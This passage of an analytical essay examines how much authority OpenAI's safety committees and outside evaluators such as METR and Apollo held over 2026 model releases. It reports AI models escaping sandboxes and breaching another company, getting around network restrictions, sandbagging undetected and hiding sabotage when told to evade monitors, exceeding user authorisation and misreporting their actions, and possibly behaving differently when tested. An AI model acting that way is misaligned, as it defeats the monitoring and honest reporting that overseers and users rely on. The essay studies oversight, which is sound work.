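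The SAG therefore has no formal authority over releases. It has more say earlier, because it approves the company's threat models, which describe how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI bases its danger thresholds on these descriptions, so the SAG can influence which results count as alarming before anyone tests the model.

The SAG's bias is probably small because its members are company leaders. In Alonso and Matouschek's model, a small bias makes it easier for leadership to promise not to overrule the group. It also makes the promise harder to observe from outside, since leadership has few occasions to break it when the two nearly always agree.

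OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began with much less power than it has now. When OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, its role was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Its four members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he helped write the committee's advice on his own decisions.

In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. Sam Altman left the committee, as Chris Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) reported. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board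 disagreed, or who would decide whether the concerns had been addressed.

OpenAI restructured in 2025. The SSC now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, while a separate company, OpenAI Group PBC, runs the business. An Associated Press interview with Kolter in Fortune (2025) describes a four-person panel with authority to halt the release of systems it finds unsafe. "Halt" sounds stronger than "delay", but both words may describe the same power. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation described the committee's role more broadly, as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the PBC.

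The SSC's place in the Foundation probably gives it some protection, because an executive who can lift an internal hold with an email can't dissolve another board's committee as easily.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 policy for complying with laws in California and the European Union, gives the SAG another small role. Before OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it has to document why they are acceptable. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform that justification "as available and appropriate". To reject the SAG's advice, leadership would at least have to write down another reason for going ahead. That makes overruling the SAG slightly harder, but the qualification leaves leadership a lot of discretion.

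### A committee that depends on leadership for its information

The SAG, like the agent in the economic models, is better informed than leadership, but the SSC is not. OpenAI says that leadership briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases. The SSC has the formal right to intervene, while leadership knows more and is probably keener to release, so the SSC is closer to a principal, with leadership as its agent.

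In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this leaves the committee with little real authority. If it learns the facts for itself about one release in ten, and leadership knows them for 95% of releases, leadership's proposal settles about 86% of releases, even though the committee could halt any of them. (This assumes that a committee without its own information would rather trust leadership than stop everything.)

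Better information would change that figure, but a stronger legal right to halt releases wouldn't. Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026 with experience from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which may help him notice what a briefing leaves out. He also became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, which gives him another source of information.

### A rule for the most dangerous models

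The 2025 framework contains a rule that could restrain OpenAI's leadership without anyone having to persuade them. It defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

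The rule still depends on judging whether the model is Critical and whether the safeguards are good enough. The SAG can advise on the safeguards, but leadership can reject its advice. Leadership can also change the rule, since the framework is the company's own policy.

OpenAI first applied the rule in 2026, to a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused only the internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

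Whether this complied with the rule depends on when the rule took effect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes past cases in which OpenAI treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. If OpenAI had done so with Astra, the rule would have applied from 7 August at the latest, and the company could have continued development only if it had already specified adequate safeguards. If the rule applied only once OpenAI had confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, it took effect on 1 September. By then the company had strengthened its safeguards and restarted its largest training run.

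On 18 August, between those two dates, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. The company explained that the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That may well be true, and the new rules may be stricter. But if leaders can rewrite a rule while deciding how to apply it to a particular model, they have only lent authority to whoever relies on the rule, as in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's phrase about decision rights.

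### The two pauses

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI paused training after each incident.

The first pause lasted two weeks and covered certain frontier training, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used the time to isolate its systems better, expand its monitoring and raise its alignment thresholds (the standards for whether a model does what its developers intend). The company then resumed smaller-scale work but waited longer to resume larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

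OpenAI also now requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitoring covers every token, or fragment of text, that a model reads or writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that it adds roughly 20% to the computing required.

The model that escaped in July had no such monitoring, because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A safety body needs a say in what the company monitors during training, because more authority over releases can't correct that kind of mistake afterwards. The halt rule gives it that say only after somebody has recognised that the model is dangerous.

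OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models lasted 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a later OpenAI post. When OpenAI announced the pause, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). On that wording, OpenAI could decide for itself when to restart training, without the agreement of a separate body.

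*Path to Astra* covers the first pause in some detail but doesn't mention the SAG or the SSC. Either body may still have recommended the pause or approved the restart, since companies often announce decisions as "we" without naming who made them.

The pauses more closely resemble delegation to a company's research teams, who normally run training as they see fit. The teams know more about their experiments than leadership does, and they probably want to keep going. After a serious breach, leadership took back some of that freedom, then returned it a few weeks later under tighter rules. On this reading, the research teams are in the position of Padró i Miquel and Yared's local ruler, and the safety bodies need not have gained or lost any authority.

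One group of staff did get a clearer power to intervene. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's monitoring alerts people who can stop a workload. ITHome reports that a newer system, the Control Room, can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Leadership can probably grant this power with little worry, because a workload stopped by mistake can be restarted. A mistaken hold on a flagship release would be far more damaging. Staff might therefore have wide discretion over individual experiments and very little over launches.

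### Releasing Astra with restrictions

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the delay might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. But by the time the article appeared on 10 August, OpenAI had already said that it would eventually release Astra. The safety bodies may therefore have been deciding how and when to release the model, not whether to release it.

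On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Reuters' *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026) describes Astra as the first OpenAI model to trigger the tougher safeguards in the company's protocol. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Other users got a model with more refusals and monitoring, which could interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the system may ask a user to review a flagged action, or stop the task if the user is working through OpenAI's API.

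The test results in *Path to Astra* supported a release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

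Other results gave a cautious adviser reasons to wait. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes hid sabotage. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its limitations, adding that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

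Suppose these restrictions amount to 0.5 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. If leadership's ideal was 0.5, it could have chosen them without listening to anyone. If its ideal was 0.4 and the safety bodies had a bias of 0.1 and full discretion, the result would also have been 0.5. Outsiders could tell these two cases apart only if they knew what leadership wanted before it heard the advice.

The *Safety overview* doesn't mention the SAG or the SSC either. The restrictions are therefore evidence that OpenAI acted more cautiously than before, but we can't tell who or what was responsible for the extra caution.

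### Shelving the next version

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, but worse at staying within what users had authorised and at telling them what it had done.

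Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that OpenAI had planned an October launch. The company intends to train the underlying model further for later versions.

NPR attributes the decision to security concerns raised by the company's own researchers. Of the 2026 decisions, this one comes closest to a case of safety advice changing what leadership did. But NPR doesn't identify the researchers as members of the SAG, and CBS News doesn't name a committee. Jain may have recommended the decision, made it, or only explained it to the press.

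It would also help to know how much leadership still wanted to launch. The timing was awkward, since OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day and its rival Anthropic released a new model on the same day. But Altman had already joined other executives in calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so it had a strong model to sell in the meantime.

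With that alternative, the company loses less by holding a release than it would in Li, Matouschek and Powell's model, where the default project is worth nothing. The power to stop a modest upgrade is weaker evidence of a safety body's authority than the power to stop a product that the company's next year depends on.

### A disputed team and a change of wording

The people who run the tests matter as much as the people who make recommendations. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

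If the newspaper was right, the SAG may have lost its main source of information shortly before it had to assess Astra. *Path to Astra* describes a preparedness evaluation that combined automated tests with work by experts, so someone was still doing evaluations. That is consistent with OpenAI's account, but also with a reorganisation that moved the same people into other teams.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described its decision process in looser language than the 2025 framework. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG made recommendations and leadership decided on them.

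The word "may" is weak evidence that the SAG has lost authority, because the sentence comes from a general explanation for the public. A new version of the framework would be much better evidence. "May" could also mean that routine decisions no longer go to the SAG because there are now so many reviews.

OpenAI is also trying to shift the burden of proof to developers. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework for it. By November it said it had introduced safety cases.

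Requiring a safety case could give a safety body more real authority without any new right to decide, because developers would have to provide evidence that a model is safe. Engineers worried about the space shuttle Columbia had to prove that there was a danger.

Suppose tests reveal the danger in 50% of dangerous models, are inconclusive for 40%, and wrongly suggest that the remaining 10% are safe. For safe models, they are inconclusive 30% of the time and otherwise suggest safety. If the safety body has to prove danger, it stops 50% of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones. If developers have to prove safety, they fail for 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones.

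If ten of every hundred models are dangerous, the change would stop four more dangerous models and 27 more safe ones. Leadership would want that only if releasing a dangerous model hurt it at least about seven times as much as holding back a safe one. It might believe this just after a serious incident and change its mind later. The benefit also depends on who judges the safety case. If leadership can accept a weak one, the change does little to shift the burden of proof.

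The table summarises what OpenAI's documents and the press reports establish about each body.

| Date | Body | Formal power | Known use | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Preparedness team | Assesses risks; no stated power to stop a release | Unclear for Astra | Press report that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes |
| May 2024 | SSC | Recommends to the full board | Reviewed a safety assessment with the board | Became independent in September 2024; Altman left |
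| September 2024 | SSC | With the full board, can delay a release | Not mentioned in OpenAI's posts on Astra's release | Moved to the Foundation's board in the 2025 restructuring |
| April 2025 | SAG | Recommends safeguards; leadership approves or rejects | Not mentioned in the same posts | In November 2026, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with it |
| November 2025 | SSC of the Foundation | Can halt a release, according to the Associated Press | Not mentioned in CBS News' account of the shelving | Christiano joined in September 2026 |

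### What a delay can reveal

A delay is good evidence of a safety body's power only if leadership would otherwise have gone ahead. Suppose an outsider thinks OpenAI's safety bodies are equally likely to be strong or weak. After a serious breach, leadership might delay 90% of the time with weak bodies and 98% of the time with strong ones. A delay then raises the outsider's estimate of the probability that the bodies are strong from 50% to only 52%.

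In a calm period, leadership might delay one release in ten if the company's safety body is weak and half of all releases if it is strong. A single delay would then raise an observer's belief that the body is strong from 50% to 83%. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed a breach, so they are much weaker evidence of a strong body than a delay in a calm period would be.

Anthropic's record shows why a company's pause and a safety body's formal power need separate evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It still paused some of its training that summer, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. CBS News also mentions this episode.

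Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board. The pledge would have given both something definite to hold leadership to, so removing it probably weakened their position in any future dispute. The later pause doesn't show that they regained that influence, because leadership can choose to pause without a pledge.

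### Did the safety bodies earn more authority?

The clearest increase in the powers of OpenAI's safety bodies came in September 2024, when the SSC gained the power to delay releases. If these bodies had earned their authority, their powers should have grown after leadership saw how they used the ones they already had. But the SSC was only about four months old and had had little time to build a record.

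By 2026 there was more of a record to judge, but the changes OpenAI announced that year were mostly better isolation, more monitoring and new tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. The company did not announce that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could now veto a release or that leadership needed the group's consent to restart training.

The SAG's real authority could have grown without any announcement if leadership found its past advice sound and began to follow it routinely. To outsiders, this would look the same as if the SAG had learned to recommend only what leadership already wanted.

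In Li and colleagues' model, an agent loses power by choosing what he prefers over what the principal prefers, which suggests a way to look for earned authority. If the safety bodies pushed an unwilling leadership into the 2026 delays, they should have had less say afterwards. OpenAI's looser wording in November fits that prediction, but one word in one post is weak support. If leadership also wanted the delays, the model would not predict a loss of power.

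### A crisis or pressure from outside

The timing suggests that a crisis led to the tighter rules. OpenAI paused training after both breaches, and in November it attributed its stronger safeguards and alignment requirements to the Hugging Face incident. NASA's reorganisations also followed accidents.

A crisis is a weaker explanation for Astra's restricted release. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI classified the model as Critical because of what it could do in tests. The 2025 framework already required stronger safeguards at that level, so OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra even if there had been no incident that summer, though perhaps less tightly or for a shorter time.

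Outside pressure on OpenAI was rising over the same months, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the crisis. Florida's attorney general sued the company in June, before the Hugging Face breach, and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due in the week that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and AI executives were to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. This pressure gave OpenAI good reason to avoid releasing a model that exceeded its instructions.

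There was also pressure against greater caution. Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, and some investors and executives argued that a slowdown would help China. California's lawsuit, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes, came in November, so it could have caused the earlier decisions only if OpenAI had expected it.

Outside pressure and a safety body can also reinforce each other. If an attorney general may later ask to see the SAG's recommendation, leadership has more to lose by rejecting it. The SAG would then have more authority than its formal position suggests, but that authority would come from the law and could shrink if the legal threat went away. OpenAI's agreement with outside evaluators, announced in November, might have a similar effect.

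### A change of leadership or greater stakes

Altman led OpenAI both when the SSC was formed and when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a new chief executive can't explain the difference between 2024 and 2026. But his preferences may have changed. By September 2026 he was publicly warning that companies lacked adequate safeguards for their most capable systems. If he meant it, leadership itself wanted more restriction than before, and the company would have become more cautious even if its safety bodies had no influence.

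The safety bodies' membership changed more than the company's leadership did. Altman left the SSC in 2024. Christiano joined in 2026, in the same month as the second pause and the shelved release, but the timing is not evidence that he had a part in either.

Greater stakes clearly contributed to the treatment of Astra, since the framework reserves its strictest rules for Critical models. On this explanation, OpenAI reached a situation for which it had written tougher instructions a year earlier, and it didn't give anybody more discretion. Higher stakes could even have reduced the safety bodies' authority, because leaders are more tempted to overrule them when a release is more important.

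Stakes alone can't explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks later. Both models came from the same line, under the same chief executive, and the danger from their abilities was probably similar. Between the two decisions, one model had got around the company's network restrictions, and GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse in tests of staying within its authorised limits. Either the poor test results or greater nervousness among the company's leaders after the second breach would be enough to explain the shelving.

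In either case, somebody had to tell leadership that the tests had gone badly, and leadership had to believe it. That is a kind of influence, even if the SAG never formally objected. To credit a safety body with more influence, outsiders would need a record of what it recommended and what leadership had intended to do before hearing the recommendation.

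## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI models

Outsiders know little about what OpenAI's internal safety committees recommended in 2026. An outside evaluator can leave a clearer record because it may publish its findings, which anyone can then compare with what the company did next. Several evaluators gained much more access to AI companies during 2026, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced that any evaluator could stop a release.

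### Four kinds of permission

A company can give an outside body access to its models and records, freedom to choose what to test, freedom to publish, or the power to stop a release, and it can grant any of these without the others. For example, an evaluator that reads a company's internal code may have to keep most of what it learns confidential, and one that can publish freely may have had no more access than an ordinary customer.

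An evaluator has formal authority over a launch only if it has the power to stop the release. Its other permissions may give it some real authority if leadership relies on its findings or worries about the public reaction to them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies usually give auditors access to private information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The companies also have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading audits. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception. The levels measure what an audit can establish, not what happens afterwards, so an auditor could reach the highest level and still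 have no power to delay a launch.

### Two government institutes

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of those companies had not yet given the institute pre-release access. The institute published its first results a month later, covering five models it did not name.

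The US government's equivalent body signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They named both models in their reports but published them after the models were released, and in each report the testers cautioned that their time had been limited.

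Outside evaluators had more access by 2025. OpenAI says that for that year's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, it gave the UK institute unpublished details of its safeguards, and the institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. The US body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a way to take control of the agent's session that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. The evaluators had real influence over the product, but it came from finding faults that OpenAI also wanted to fix.

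The UK institute said in its 2024 statement on evaluations that it isn't a regulator, doesn't declare systems safe and isn't responsible for companies' release decisions.

CAISI had more freedom when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because anyone can download them. It could choose its own tests and publish a critical report in September 2025 without asking DeepSeek for anything. But CAISI still answered to the US government, and the Commerce Secretary used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI.

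### METR's changing terms

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses what AI models can do and what risks they pose. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, it takes no payment for this work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

Outside evaluators began with limited access to AI models. When METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in early 2023, it worked on early versions of the model and could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgement would require both the final version and fine-tuning.

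METR had to get OpenAI's approval for its August 2025 report on GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what the report had left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. He also mentioned an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. OpenAI launched GPT-5 six days later, which left little time to act on any alarming findings.

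METR's terms have varied since then:

| Period | What METR examined | What it could see | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other private material | A review of Anthropic's argument |
| February–March 2026 | AI agents in use inside four companies | The companies' most capable internal models and their raw reasoning | A report without company approval, though companies could redact private information |
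| July–August 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI had redacted |
| August–October 2026 | How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Data on unreleased models, and staff interviews | Its main conclusions, without most of the key evidence |
| From October 2026 | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Findings that Anthropic can't veto but can partly redact |

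METR also gained more say over its questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic made the case for its own models' safety and METR criticised that case. Anthropic again shared an unredacted risk report before METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, however, METR built the case itself. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale but couldn't make such an operation hard to shut down. METR did not tie the exercise to any model release, and its agreements gave it no way to make the companies respond.

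Freedom to publish has grown less steadily. In the spring project, no company could block the report. In the July pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, saw more of the company's systems but could tell the public less. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary of the 61-page report they gave OpenAI. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they also couldn't independently disclose the redactions, though they could in some earlier evaluations.

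### Does criticism cost an evaluator its access?

Li, Matouschek and Powell's agent loses power by going against the principal's wishes, but METR's record at Anthropic doesn't follow that pattern. In May, METR (2026) concluded in a review that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released the model.

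Five months later, METR had desks at Anthropic. A careful critic may be more valuable to a company than a compliant one, because people believe the critic when it agrees. But the review didn't threaten a product, since Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale and METR accepted the overall conclusion. Anthropic was also under far more public pressure in October than in May. The fact that METR wasn't penalized for this criticism is weak evidence that a more damaging one would also go unpunished.

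METR has been unusually open about its incentives. The *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships with companies affected how it designed the project and how hard it pushed back on redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how many criticisms it left out.

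METR also let any company leave the project silently before approving the use of its private information. Because nobody else sees a silent exit, the company loses no trust by leaving, and its exit can make the remaining companies look safer than the industry is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all companies have a serious problem. A company with a problem leaves the evaluation 40% of the time when the evaluator gets close to finding it, and a company without one leaves 5% of the time for some ordinary reason. Among the companies that stay, only 39% have a problem. If exits were public, a reader who saw a company leave could conclude that it was 89% likely to have a problem, so a company with something to hide would find it much harder to leave. Nobody outside METR's project knows whether any company left it.

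### More access and more redaction

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that an evaluator with inside access may be unable to publish much of its evidence. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them.

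Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a safety reason. But a deeper evaluation draws on more information that competitors shouldn't see, which gives the company reason to redact more of the evidence.

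METR's contract let it disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its findings. That is much better than the July terms at OpenAI, because readers at least know they are relying on METR's judgement.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could say this publicly but couldn't decide that the threshold had been crossed or impose the consequences. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

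A damaging report can still deter a release by making it more expensive. Suppose a report that fully convinced readers would cost a company 6 in lost customers and legal trouble. The company would hold back a release worth 5 but go ahead with one worth 10. If redactions left readers only half convinced, the expected cost would fall to 3, and the company would go ahead with both. Publication therefore gives an evaluator less influence over a release the more the company values it.

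### The September pledges

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures.

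On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then negotiated over how much control they would keep. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes earlier reporting that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and says Anthropic later became more open.

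Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees got company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's staff could share information with them as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. McCandlish says the acceleration assessment was separate from this pledge and began well before it.

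Anthropic is also building a three-tier system for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, and those in the top tier also get employee-like access. Only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said publicly that it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after that review.

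This arrangement comes closer to earned discretion than any other described here. METR had also reviewed several Anthropic risk reports before it reached the top tier. Anthropic decides whether SecureBio's review was good enough, so its offer to SecureBio could reward agreement as easily as accuracy. Outsiders could more easily tell which it rewards if Anthropic published the criteria for promotion in advance.

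On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is to look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, according to ITPro. Goodfire is to analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

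Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or feasibility, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it looks bad. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes.

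The assessors' contact with staff is also limited. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

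Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right on the published terms, since few employees work under a list of approved colleagues. He also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Unless someone keeps track of both promises, OpenAI could be judged by the easier one.

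### Who can end the arrangement

No law required either company to let these evaluators in, and both choose who does the work. Either can decline to renew an agreement or offer the next evaluator less access. Anthropic's agreements bind the METR team to confidentiality, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. Reuters mentions no minimum term that would bind Anthropic.

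Apollo's four-month term protects it much less than a non-renewable term would, because both sides talk about going further afterwards. An assessor that wants a second term has to consider how OpenAI will react to its first report.

The best protection for evaluators in these agreements may be the right to describe the limits of their own access, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". A company can still cut an evaluator off, but other evaluators and the public can find out, and the company loses trust. Companies can withdraw future access much more easily than they can take back a report that people have already read.

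### Authority that comes from law

A government can give an evaluator authority that the company never granted:

| Source of authority | What it provides | Who can weaken or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge and contract | Access and publication on agreed terms | The company, by not renewing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A promise to use outside auditors or evaluators | Any company that signed it |
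| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | State legislators or a court |
| EU AI Act | Access on demand, fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | EU legislators or the EU's courts |

The White House accord is closer to a pledge than a law, because no court can enforce it. Six technology companies signed it, and Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that ignored it might anger the president, but that risk lasts only as long as he cares about the accord.

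The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, request access to a model's API or source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

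The Commission therefore holds all four powers for models on the EU market, and a company can't revoke any of them. This resembles outsourcing in Alonso and Matouschek's sense, except that the company's leadership didn't choose to transfer the powers. The transfer also excludes sales outside the EU and some decisions during training.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, but AI companies release models more often than that. OpenAI released one flagship and shelved its successor within a month, so annual auditors would often examine decisions that no longer mattered. If auditors check a company against its own safety policy, the company could also change the policy before the audit.

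Two California bills, as drafted in 2025, would regulate the auditors themselves. SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's designation, so certifiers would need to keep his confidence. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct.

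A government that does no testing of its own can also have the power to stop a model. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* reports that Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US government directive. On the same day Epoch AI, a research group, published an independent evaluation of both models. The account comes from a small consultancy's news brief, so it needs some caution. If it is accurate, Epoch AI was free to publish its evaluation, but the power to stop the models lay with the government.

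### Does a statute remove the need to earn discretion?

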